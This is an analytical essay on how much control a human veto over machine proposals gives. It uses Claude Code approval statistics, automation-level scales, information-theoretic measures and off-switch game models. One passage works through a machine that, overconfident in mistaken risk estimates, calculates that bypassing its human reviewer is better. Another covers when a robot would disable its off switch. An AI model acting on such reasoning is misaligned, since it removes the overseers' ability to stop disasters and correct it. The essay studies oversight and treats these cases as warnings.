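# Human Veto Power over Machine Proposals: Bits of Selection, Rare Catastrophes and Control

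## When a machine proposes and a person can refuse

A veto over machine proposals divides a decision between a machine, which searches for an action and proposes it, and a person, who approves or refuses it. Such arrangements exist in programming, shipping and weapons. People disagree about how much control a veto gives the person, partly because there is more than one way to measure what a refusal contributes.

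Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a clear example. A programmer describes a task, and the software reads files, writes code and drafts commands for the computer to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default settings, under which the software asked for permission before every file change and command. The programmer could approve or refuse each request, and a busy day brought dozens or hundreds of them.

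Here Claude Code is the proposer, which searches for options and puts one forward. The programmer is the reviewer, who can approve or refuse a proposal but does not write it. The programmer also set the task, which is a separate and larger power. The reviewer's power to stop a proposal is a veto, and whatever happens after a refusal is the fallback. The value of a veto depends on the fallback as well as the proposal. When a programmer refuses a command, the fallback is usually harmless, since the files stay as they were. But if someone watching over an unmanned ship refuses a turn that the ship's computer proposes, the ship holds its course, and there may be rocks ahead.

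According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual actions but refuse 39 percent of whole plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve small requests by reflex. The rate alone cannot establish that, because most commands are routine and should be approved.

A test the company ran is better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, gave them coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session,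 but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The company published these figures about its own product to justify changing it, and people in a vendor's test environment have less to lose than people working on their own files. Even so, only a very large correction would close the gap between the testers and the automated check.

Anthropic put the automated check in the reviewer's place, making it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. An October 22 update announced the same default for most of the company's Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code looks for another route or asks the person for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking about each action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Many programmers had already given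 up part of their veto. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

### Approval before action and stopping after launch

Long before there were programming assistants, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* and set out ten levels of automation, from which most later scales derive. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces a version that the American Bureau of Shipping uses. At its lowest level the computer offers no help. At the next three it offers a full set of alternatives, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At the fifth level the computer carries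 out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At the seventh it acts and informs the human afterwards. Over the last three levels it tells the human less and less, until at the tenth it ignores the human entirely.

The reviewer can approve or refuse at both the fifth and sixth levels, but silence has a different effect at each. At the fifth level the machine needs approval, so a reviewer who is asleep, busy or cut off from the network has in effect refused, and the fallback stands. At the sixth, an absent reviewer has in effect approved, because the machine proceeds unless someone objects.

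The National Academies report quotes a British industry code for unmanned craft under 24 metres long that explicitly distinguishes permission from veto. Under "Directed" control, a vessel acts only if the operator commands or permits it. Under "Delegated" control, it reports what it intends to do, gives the operator a certain time to object, and acts if there is no objection. Bureau Veritas, an international certification agency, distinguishes a level at which the human must confirm the system's decisions from the next level, at which the system acts without waiting for confirmation but always reports its actions to the human.

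A person who learns of an action only once it is under way may still be able to stop it. Unlike an advance veto, this prevents only the part of the action that has not yet happened, but it takes much less work, and users of Claude Code move towards it as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the software run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 percent by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the software between starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that these users still oversee the software, but by a different method, and that what counts is being able to step in when it matters.

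That conclusion holds only when intervening can still help. Anthropic's study also sampled nearly a million individual actions by AI agents, which are AI systems that can run programs, send messages and use other software. About 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Both figures are uncertain because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and the company could not inspect the underlying data by hand. The irreversible category includes actions such as emailing a customer, so few of them may be serious. But 0.8 percent of a million is about 8,000 actions, and the power to stop an agent after launch may come too late for those.

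Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice separate from its capability, since even a highly capable agent has little autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before each action. They sort agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents inside organisations, adopts these five roles and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank. In its summary, an agent turns to an approver only in specified risky situations that require approval, while an observer can only monitor the agent.

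These scales record who may act and who may object, not how much the reviewer accomplishes. A person can have great authority on such a scale while doing almost nothing. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described automation as creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### A running example

We can compare different measures of a veto using one small numerical example. The example relies on expected value, which is the average of an uncertain result's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. It is calculated by multiplying each value by its probability and adding up the products. A ticket that pays 50 units one time in ten, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5 units.

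Suppose a machine makes proposals one at a time and a person approves or refuses each one. One proposal in 1,000 is a disaster that loses 10,000 units. The rest yield 5 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so most yield between 4 and 6. Refusal yields 0. The numbers are made up, and the units could be money, hours of work or anything else that can be added up.

If the reviewer approves everything, 1,000 proposals will on average bring in 999 × 5 = 4,995 units and lose 10,000, for a net loss of 5,005 units, or about 5 per proposal. So the machine does harm on average when nobody checks it, even though 999 of every 1,000 proposals do good. A reviewer who refused everything without reading it would do better, because the net result would be 0.

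Experience is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If each proposal independently carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, there is a 90 percent chance of seeing 100 in a row without a disaster, and a 37 percent chance of seeing 1,000. During such a run, a reviewer who approves everything looks better than one who sometimes refuses, because each refusal gives up 5 units with no visible benefit.

The approval rate is no better as a guide. A perfect reviewer, who refused every disastrous proposal and nothing else, would approve 99.9 percent of these proposals, more than the 97 percent Anthropic reports for its users. A reviewer who never looked would approve 100 percent. An observer could hardly tell these two reviewers apart by their approval rates alone.

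Ordinary proposals also vary little in value. Refusal, at 0, is five standard deviations below their average, so an ordinary proposal is almost never worse than refusal. Choosing better among ordinary proposals would typically change the result by a unit or two, while refusing a disaster changes it by 10,000.

The example assumes that the reviewer sees each proposal once and cannot amend it, that refusing loses only the proposal's benefit, and that the harm from the disaster has a definite value. Each of these assumptions fails in some real cases.

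### The dispute over what the reviewer contributes

Imagine that the person in the example does the job perfectly, and refuses every disaster. How much of what happens is that person's doing?

On one view, a person who can only accept or refuse a machine's proposals has very little influence over what happens. The machine may have searched a million possible actions to find the one it proposes, and the person then adds a yes or a no. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring this kind of work in bits, where each bit is one halving of the possibilities as a process narrows them toward its target. By this measure, the machine does nearly all of the selecting. The machine also determines the range of possible outcomes, because the reviewer cannot approve an action it never proposes, however good that action may be.

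In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much the outcomes of a joint system depend on the human and how much on the automation. They apply the model to weapons that detect and engage targets with some human involvement, and find that the human's comparative responsibility is often low, even when the designers have given the human major functions. For that reason, they consider broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading. They acknowledge that the model ignores timing and assumes that the system behaves the same way over time and that the analyst knows the characteristics of both human and machine.

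The opposing view is that a veto's importance depends on which outcomes the person excludes. Yudkowsky's essay, while making a different point, describes a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position takes only one bit. The stakes are smaller in the running example, but refusing one disaster still saves as much as 2,000 approved ordinary proposals bring in. People who hold this view would judge a veto by its outcome difference, which is the expected value with the human choice minus the expected value without it.

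Part of the disagreement is about what information goes into the measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several proposals, starting from a default, which is what one would expect if nobody acted, and a set of preferences. The preferences can be a ranking, which records only that one outcome is better than another, or a utility function, which also records by how much. A ranking alone leaves out the 10,000 units in the running example and records a disaster only as the worst outcome. Averaging can also hide a rare event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses one measure for the human's average contribution over repeated interactions and two others for a single past event. Those two measure what the human uniquely added to the information behind the decision and how reasonable the human's action was.

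A third view holds that control is different from both the amount of selection and the value of what the person prevents. A reviewer who tosses a coin over each proposal in the running example prevents half of the disasters and cuts the average loss from about 5 units per proposal to about 2.5. But it would be odd to say that this reviewer controls the machine, because the refusals don't seem to be connected to what the proposals contain.

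Douer and Meyer describe several ways in which that connection can fail. The person may lack the authority the role demands, or may have it but receive all information through the same automated system that makes the recommendation, with no way to check it. In such cases, they warn, the human can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the legal and moral blame when the system fails. Such worries motivate the demand for meaningful human control, a standard used mainly for weapons, under which human involvement must be more than nominal. Anthropic's testers would be hard to judge by this standard, because they had full authority to refuse and the text of the dangerous command was on their screens, yet 910 of the 1,053 approved it.

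## What a count of bits says about a veto

The claim that a reviewer contributes very little rests on a particular way of counting. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky takes the outcome that a process reached and asks how likely an outcome at least that good would have been without the process. The number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability:

bits = −log₂(default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

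*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second-best of eight possible outcomes. If all eight are equally likely by default, the chance of doing at least that well is 2 in 8, or a quarter, so the achievement counts as 2 bits. The best outcome would count as 3 bits, and the worst as 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

The calculation uses only a ranking of the outcomes and their default probabilities. If the eight outcomes are prizes from $1 to $8, winning the $7 prize counts as 2 bits, and it still does if bankruptcy replaces the $1 prize.

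Counting bits requires only a ranking of outcomes, and people can often agree that one outcome is better than another without agreeing on how much better. Bits also allow comparisons between unrelated processes, since finding the best of 1,024 molecules and finding the best of 1,024 delivery routes both count as 10 bits. Attempts to include amounts of value in the formula have had problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version that measures each outcome's utility from the worst possible outcome upwards. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can then make the result arbitrarily low. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate exact bits for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal standard for judging practical methods.

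### How information limits steering

Bits also matter because information limits how precisely a choice can steer. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), expressed this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces eight kinds of disturbance, its regulator has two possible responses, and under either response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than four kinds. A choice between two responses carries one bit, so it removes at most one bit of variety.

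Touchette and Lloyd proved a related limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They compared open-loop control, which acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, which observes first. A timer that turns on the heating at six every morning is open-loop, and a thermostat is closed-loop. Their theorem is about how much entropy, or uncertainty, each kind of control can remove from a system:

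ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove. The last term is the mutual information between the system X and the controller C. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) explains mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. So, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* puts it, each bit that a controller learns about the system lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

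These limits make it hard to steer a machine by approving and refusing its proposals. Singling out one action from a million takes about 20 bits, or at least 20 yes-or-no answers. Twenty are enough only if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half, and a reviewer doesn't choose the questions. If the machine offered its million options one at a time in random order, a reviewer who would accept only the best would judge about 500,000 of them on average.

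Stopping a disaster takes much less information than finding the best action. Refusal leads to the same fallback whatever the machine proposed, so Ashby's assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes doesn't hold. In the running example, a reviewer who refuses every proposal unread, which is open-loop control, removes all uncertainty about whether a disaster will happen. A reviewer who refuses only the disasters removes the same uncertainty and also keeps the 5 units that an ordinary proposal brings in. The entropy of "disaster or no disaster" is zero in both cases, because entropy measures how uncertain a result is, not how good it is. The mathematics of control can partly account for costs. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions, under which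 each further step away from the ideal adds at least as much cost as the one before.

### Three counts for the same veto

In the running example, one reviewer refuses every disaster and nothing else. At least three figures, all in bits, could describe what this reviewer does, and the largest is nearly 7,000 times the smallest. Mixing them up causes much confusion.

The smallest figure measures how far the veto narrows the range of outcomes. Without a reviewer, 99.9 percent of proposals would cause no disaster. The veto removes the worst 0.1 percent, which narrows the possibilities by −log₂(0.999), or about 0.0014 bits. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same answer for a refused disaster, because the outcome is 0 units and the chance of doing at least that well without the reviewer was almost exactly 99.9 percent. If the machine found the best of a million actions, it did about 20 bits of selecting,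 nearly 14,000 times as much as the veto.

The average signal is how much an observer learns, on average, from one of the reviewer's answers. An approval is almost certain, so it carries 0.0014 bits. A refusal has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it carries log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.999 × 0.0014 + 0.001 × 10, or about 0.011 bits per answer. For this reviewer, the average signal is also the mutual information between the answer and whether the proposal was a disaster.

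The 10 bits that a single refusal carries are its surprise, which depends only on how rare refusals are. Comparing them with the machine's 20 bits therefore doesn't show that the veto is useful. A reviewer who refused one proposal in 1,000 because of a spelling mistake would also produce 10 bits with each refusal. The average signal can also mislead, because a reviewer who tosses a coin sends a full bit with every answer, almost 90 times the average for the perfect reviewer.

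The objection that bits ignore what the reviewer refused applies mainly to how people use the narrowing. The arithmetic is correct when they compare 0.0014 bits with 20, but the comparison doesn't show that the reviewer's contribution is unimportant. Suppose a disaster lost 10 units instead of 10,000. Each refusal would prevent a thousandth as much harm, yet the narrowing would still be 0.0014 bits, because the ranking and the probabilities would be the same. The average signal and the surprise wouldn't change either, so switching to another of these counts doesn't meet the objection. The decision analyst Ronald Howard made a similar criticism of Shannon's measure of information.

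The narrowing also depends on what counts as the default. The figure of 0.0014 bits applies when the machine acts unless someone stops it. If the machine needs approval instead, the default outcome is always 0 units. The default probability of doing as well as an approved proposal that brings in 5 units is then zero, and the formula gives an infinite number of bits. This doesn't mean that the reviewer has infinite power, but the same person, giving the same answers to the same proposals, can get a tiny score or an infinite one depending on what happens when nobody answers. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem, and the veto example supports that argument.

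### Responsibility as a share of uncertainty

Douer and Meyer avoid part of this difficulty by measuring a share instead of a total. Their responsibility score is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the person and the machine end up taking. Y stands for all the automation's variables, including what its sensors detect, how it analyses the readings and which action it selects. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action when Y is unknown, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains when Y is known. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person. The score is 0 if the automation completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the automation.

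Suppose a machine recommends acting half the time and doing nothing the other half. The person overrides 1 in 1,000 of the recommendations to act and accepts all the others. When the machine recommends doing nothing, no uncertainty remains about the outcome. When it recommends acting, the person's answer carries the same 0.011 bits as before, so H(Z|Y), the average over both cases, is about 0.0057 bits. H(Z) is almost exactly 1 bit, because the action goes ahead very nearly half the time. The score is therefore about 0.6 percent. A person who never overrides the machine scores zero, even if the threat of a refusal keeps the machine from recommending disasters.

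Now suppose that the person tosses a coin whenever the machine recommends acting. H(Z|Y) rises to 0.5 bits and H(Z) falls to about 0.81, which gives a score of 62 percent. A person can therefore score high without good judgement, because the score measures only how much of the action the automation's side of the process leaves undetermined. Douer and Meyer exclude coin-tossers from their theoretical results by assuming a rational person who knows how reliable the automation is and makes the best use of all the information.

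They applied the model, with this assumption, to a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. The person and the automation each observe a different property of the object, such as its appearance or its electromagnetic signature. Each has a detection sensitivity, the gap between the average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. In the main example, one object in five is a target. The person always makes the final decision and can order an attack on an object that the automation has classified as a non-target, which is more than a veto allows.

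Even with that authority, the person's responsibility falls below 20 percent once the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and it is close to zero once the automation is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's responsibility is 40 to 60 percent if both are good at the task and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor classifier gives the person little information. These figures are the same whether the weapon needs the person's authorisation or attacks unless the person aborts, so the model does not capture how the two arrangements differ when the reviewer is absent.

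The low scores also depend on the person and the automation's designers attaching the same values to hits and mistakes. If they don't, a rational person has a reason to go against a more accurate machine. Someone who minds killing civilians much more than the designers did will want stronger evidence before approving an attack. Douer and Meyer find that when the automation is three times as sensitive as the person, a large difference between the person's values and the designers' (enough that the evidence they each require differs more than tenfold) raises the person's score from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

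The stakes therefore affect the score only by changing how a rational person behaves. In the example of the machine that recommends acting half the time, anyone who overrides 1 in 1,000 of those recommendations scores 0.6 percent, whether the overrides prevent disasters or trivial errors. The score also wouldn't help an inquiry into one refusal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* explains that nobody can calculate it for a single past event, because one decision doesn't reveal the underlying probabilities.

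### A score of zero in a dairy

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk containers. Each container has a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator trusts that alert, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can check any alert by walking over and looking inside, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

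The factory gets almost 3,900 true alerts for each false one. Operators also have some idea of which containers they filled recently, and estimated that they would be right about a container 90 percent of the time. But true alerts are so common that even when an operator thinks a container still has milk in it, there is a 99.8 percent chance that it is empty. Trusting the alert then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking, so the best policy is to flush the container after every alert. Under that policy, the sensor completely determines the operator's action, so H(Z|Y) and the score are both zero.

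A score of zero is right here. A wire from the sensor to the flushing system would produce the same results as an operator who follows the best policy, so the operator adds nothing to the decision. But if ruining a container of milk cost more than about 330,000 shekels, the operator should check whenever memory and sensor disagree, and the score would rise above zero.

The researchers also described a false alert that led to a loss of 10,000 shekels, and asked five people at the factory how responsible the operator was. A control-room operator thought the responsibility was low. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave similar ratings. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but they show how someone could be blamed for following the best available policy. Still, the supervisor had a reasonable point, because in the story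 the shift manager had filled the container half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. In the calculation, the operator has only an imperfect memory to compare with the sensor, and better information might have justified a different action.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

The dairy calculation describes what an ideal operator would do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments, with students in Tel Aviv, on how real people compare. The students had to accept or reject factory items using two imperfect clues to whether each item was defective. One was the length of a rectangle, and the other was a red or green light showing an automated classifier's verdict.

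In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a weak classifier and a strong one. The rectangles they saw gave half of the students good information and the other half poor information. In the second, 30 students with poor information used two strong classifiers. One matched the students' own payoffs, and the other accepted many false alarms to miss almost no defects. The researchers compared an ideal student's theoretical score with a measured score calculated from the students' actual choices.

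| Experiment | Student's own information | Classifier | Theoretical score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Poor | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| First | Poor | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| First | Good | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| First | Good | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Poor | Strong, same payoffs | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Poor | Strong, different payoffs | 73% | 85% |

The model predicted the pattern well, including the large effect of different payoffs. The students also filled in questionnaires about how much they had contributed. Their sense of responsibility closely followed the measured scores, with a correlation of 0.94, but that figure comes from only six group averages. Further analysis suggested that students' sense of responsibility depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on how much they had contributed.

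The conditions were favourable for learning because forty percent of the items were defective and the students found out after every answer whether they had been right. A reviewer watching for a disaster that occurs once in 1,000 proposals gets far less practice.

The model's predictions were least accurate for students who had poor information and a strong classifier with the same payoffs. An ideal student would have had a responsibility score of 12 percent, but the real ones had 46 percent in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, because they relied too much on their own eyes. In both experiments, the students and the classifier together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so these students would have made better decisions by obeying the classifier's light.

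## Measuring a veto by the difference it makes to outcomes

A measure that depends only on probabilities can give higher scores to worse decisions, as it did with the students in Tel Aviv. Ronald Howard objected to such measures in "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He pointed out that under Shannon's theory, losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. He argued that a theory that leaves out consequences cannot describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker.

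Howard proposed valuing information by how much it improves the decision. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact costs before bidding would raise the expected profit by 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid instead would raise it by 27/96. At any given precision, the rival bid is only one bit more uncertain than the costs, because its range is twice as wide. Yet knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then decide whether to win the contract.

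The same method works for a veto. Its outcome difference is the expected gain from having the human choice, and calculating it requires deciding what would happen without that choice.

### What a perfect reviewer is worth

Let U be the value of a proposal, and let refusal be worth 0. A perfect reviewer approves a proposal only if U is above 0, so each proposal yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. If the machine would otherwise run with nobody checking it, the reviewer's gain over unreviewed running is

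E[max(U, 0)] − E[U]

where E stands for expected value. In the running example, this is 4.995 − (−5.005), or 10 units per proposal. It equals the expected loss from disasters, 0.001 × 10,000, because the reviewer removes that loss and changes almost nothing else.

But anyone who knew these figures would switch the machine off before letting it run unreviewed. The best policy without a reviewer is either to approve everything or to refuse everything, whichever has the higher expected value. The reviewer's gain over that policy is

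E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which in the running example is 4.995 − 0, or about 5 units per proposal.

The choice of baseline also changes which of the reviewer's answers matter. If the machine would otherwise run without review, the reviewer makes no difference to 999 proposals in 1,000 and saves 10,000 units by refusing the other one. If the machine would otherwise be switched off, the disaster would not have happened anyway, so the whole gain comes from the 999 approvals.

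If the disaster caused a loss of 10 million units, the veto's gain over running the machine without review would rise from 10 units per proposal to 10,000, but its gain over the best policy without review would still be about 5. The claim that refusing one catastrophe outweighs a lot of search therefore assumes that the machine would otherwise have run unchecked. That assumption is reasonable only if the organisation would have run the machine without a veto rather than shut it down.

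The second formula comes from a model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot wants to serve a person but is unsure how much the person would value a certain action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

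where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the person never makes a mistake, Δ is the smaller of two amounts, the expected benefit from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones. In the running example these are 4.995 and 10, so Δ is 4.995. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative. They use Δ to study when a robot would leave its off switch working, not to measure human control, but the arithmetic is the same.

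In their model, if the person's answers are unrelated to the action's value, the expected result is a weighted average of acting and not acting, which cannot beat the better of the two. A reviewer therefore has to be able to tell good proposals from bad ones to improve on the best unreviewed policy. In the running example, the reviewer who tosses a coin does 2.5 units worse per proposal than someone who switches the machine off.

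### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss some disasters, refuse some good proposals and take time over both. Let m be the miss rate, f the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses, and c the cost of reviewing one proposal. In the running example, rounding 4.995 to 5,

gain over unreviewed running = 10(1 − m) − 5f − c

gain over switching the machine off = 5(1 − f) − 10m − c

A reviewer who misses 20 percent of disasters, refuses 10 percent of good proposals and uses up half a unit per review gains 7 units over running the machine without review and 2 units over switching it off.

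A reviewer who misses more than half of the disasters cannot make this machine worth running, even if reviews are free and there are no false rejections. Anthropic's hired testers missed 86.4 percent. A reviewer with that miss rate and no other errors would improve the result by 1.4 units per proposal compared with running the machine unreviewed, but the machine would still lose 3.6 units per proposal. With the company's automated check, which missed 11 percent, the machine would make a profit of 3.9 units per proposal. The testers would therefore reduce the loss if the machine were going to run anyway, but would cause a loss if it ran only because they were there.

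False rejections matter much less, because catching one disaster makes up for 2,000 false rejections. A reviewer should therefore refuse any proposal with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster. The average proposal has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so a reviewer who has learned nothing about a proposal should refuse it, and should approve it only on evidence that at least halves the risk.

Howard observed that no real source of information could be worth more than perfect information. A perfect reviewer improves on the best unreviewed policy by 5 units, so no reviewer is worth more than that per proposal. If a proper review took 6 units' worth of someone's time, it would be better to switch the machine off.

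Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend their model to people who make mistakes. Suppose that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess about whether to act. The first term is what the person's judgement contributes, and the second is the loss the overrides would cause if they were random. A car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler's choice would give it almost no information.

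They focus on a mild kind of mistake, though the formula allows for many others. They assume that the chance of approving a proposal worth U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more erratic person. With β at 1, the person wrongly refuses a proposal worth 5 units about 0.7 percent of the time, and practically never approves a disaster that loses 10,000. Errors are therefore common only when little is at stake, which is a poor description of Anthropic's testers.

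A machine that calculates Δ for itself may also get the probabilities wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the running example catches every disaster but refuses 1 percent of good proposals, and the machine wrongly estimates that only one proposal in a million is disastrous. It then calculates that the reviewer prevents an average loss of 0.01 units per proposal but causes an average loss of 0.05, so bypassing the reviewer seems better for everyone. In fact, the reviewer prevents an average loss of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine will be hard to correct if it is too confident in its own estimates of value, and ineffective if it is not confident enough.

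Later work supports the warning. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

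### A veto compared with search

Measuring the difference in outcomes puts search and a veto on the same scale. Suppose that the machine in the running example generates 1,024 candidates before each proposal and puts forward the one with the highest ordinary benefit, which is 10 bits of selection. The best of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the search adds about 3.2 units. Suppose also that the search cannot distinguish disastrous candidates from ordinary ones, so the winner still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disastrous.

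| Arrangement | Average result per proposal | Average result if the owner can switch the machine off |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no veto | −5.0 | 0 |
| Search only | −1.8 | 0 |
| Perfect veto only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Search and perfect veto | 8.2 | 8.2 |

If the machine would run anyway, the veto adds 10 units per proposal and the search adds 3.2. The veto's contribution is a thousandth of the loss from a disaster, so it exceeds the search's only if that loss is more than about 3,200 units. The break-even point is the same if the owner can switch the machine off, because at that loss the machine is worth running even without a reviewer.

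Searching through more candidates improves the best one only slowly. Choosing the best of a million takes 20 bits of selection and gives a result about 4.9 units better than average. Matching the veto's 10-unit gain would take more than 10²² candidates, or about 76 bits, although the veto narrows the range of outcomes by only 0.0014 bits.

These results depend on ordinary proposals being similar. If their standard deviation were 4 units instead of 1, choosing the best of 1,024 would gain about 13 units, while the veto would gain only a little over 10. Whether a veto is worth more than search therefore depends on how much ordinary proposals vary and on how likely and how severe the disasters are.

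The separate contributions of search and the veto also don't sum to their joint contribution. If the owner can switch the machine off, search alone adds nothing and a veto alone adds 5 units, but together they add 8.2. Howard found the same effect in his bidding example, where learning the company's costs is worth 1/96 and learning the rival bid is worth 27/96, but learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of 28/96. So there is no single correct way to divide the 8.2 units between search and the reviewer.

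If the machine can instead rank candidates by their true value, disasters included, one bit of selection gives a better average result than a perfect veto without search. With one bit, the machine chooses the better of two candidates, which leads to disaster only if both are disastrous. The chance of that is one in a million if the two risks are independent. The choice also adds about half a unit of ordinary benefit, so the average result is about 5.6 units.

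Search can also make disasters more likely. Suppose disastrous candidates look 2 units better on average than ordinary ones, perhaps because a reckless shortcut appears to save time. If the machine picks the best-looking of 1,024 candidates, it will pick a disaster about 11 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent. The average loss would be more than 1,000 units per proposal, so the reviewer would have far more loss to prevent.

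### Objections to outcome difference

A fair criticism of this measure is that it depends on the baseline, as the count of bits also does. The same perfect reviewer is worth 10 units if the machine would otherwise run unchecked and 5 if it would otherwise be off. If the reviewer would be replaced by an automated check that caught 89 percent of disasters and made no false rejections, the reviewer would be worth only 1.1. The figure that applies depends on what would happen if the reviewer left, which evidence can help to settle. It is 10 under a rule that treats silence as approval and 5 under a rule that requires approval.

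A harder case is one in which two perfect reviewers must both approve each proposal. If either left, the other would still reject every disastrous proposal, so each reviewer has an outcome difference of zero. But if both left and the machine kept running, the result would fall by 10 units per proposal, so the two zeros do not mean that both reviewers can be removed.

The zeros are the right figures for deciding whether to keep paying for a second reviewer when the first is perfect. To measure what the pair contributes, we have to imagine removing both. Game theorists sometimes divide a joint result by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could join. This method gives each reviewer 5 units, but it is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't predict what would happen if one of them left.

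When reviewers are imperfect, a second one usually makes some difference. If each misses 20 percent of disasters and their mistakes are independent, one reviewer saves 8 units per proposal and two save 9.6. If they always miss the same disasters, the second saves nothing more.

Inventing a terrible outcome for a veto to prevent can inflate the utility-based bit count in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, even if the outcome is impossible. An impossible outcome doesn't affect the outcome difference, because an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an expected value. Adding 100 units to the utility of every outcome also leaves the difference unchanged, so it doesn't matter where the utility scale starts. Changing the size of the unit changes the figures for search and the veto in the same proportion.

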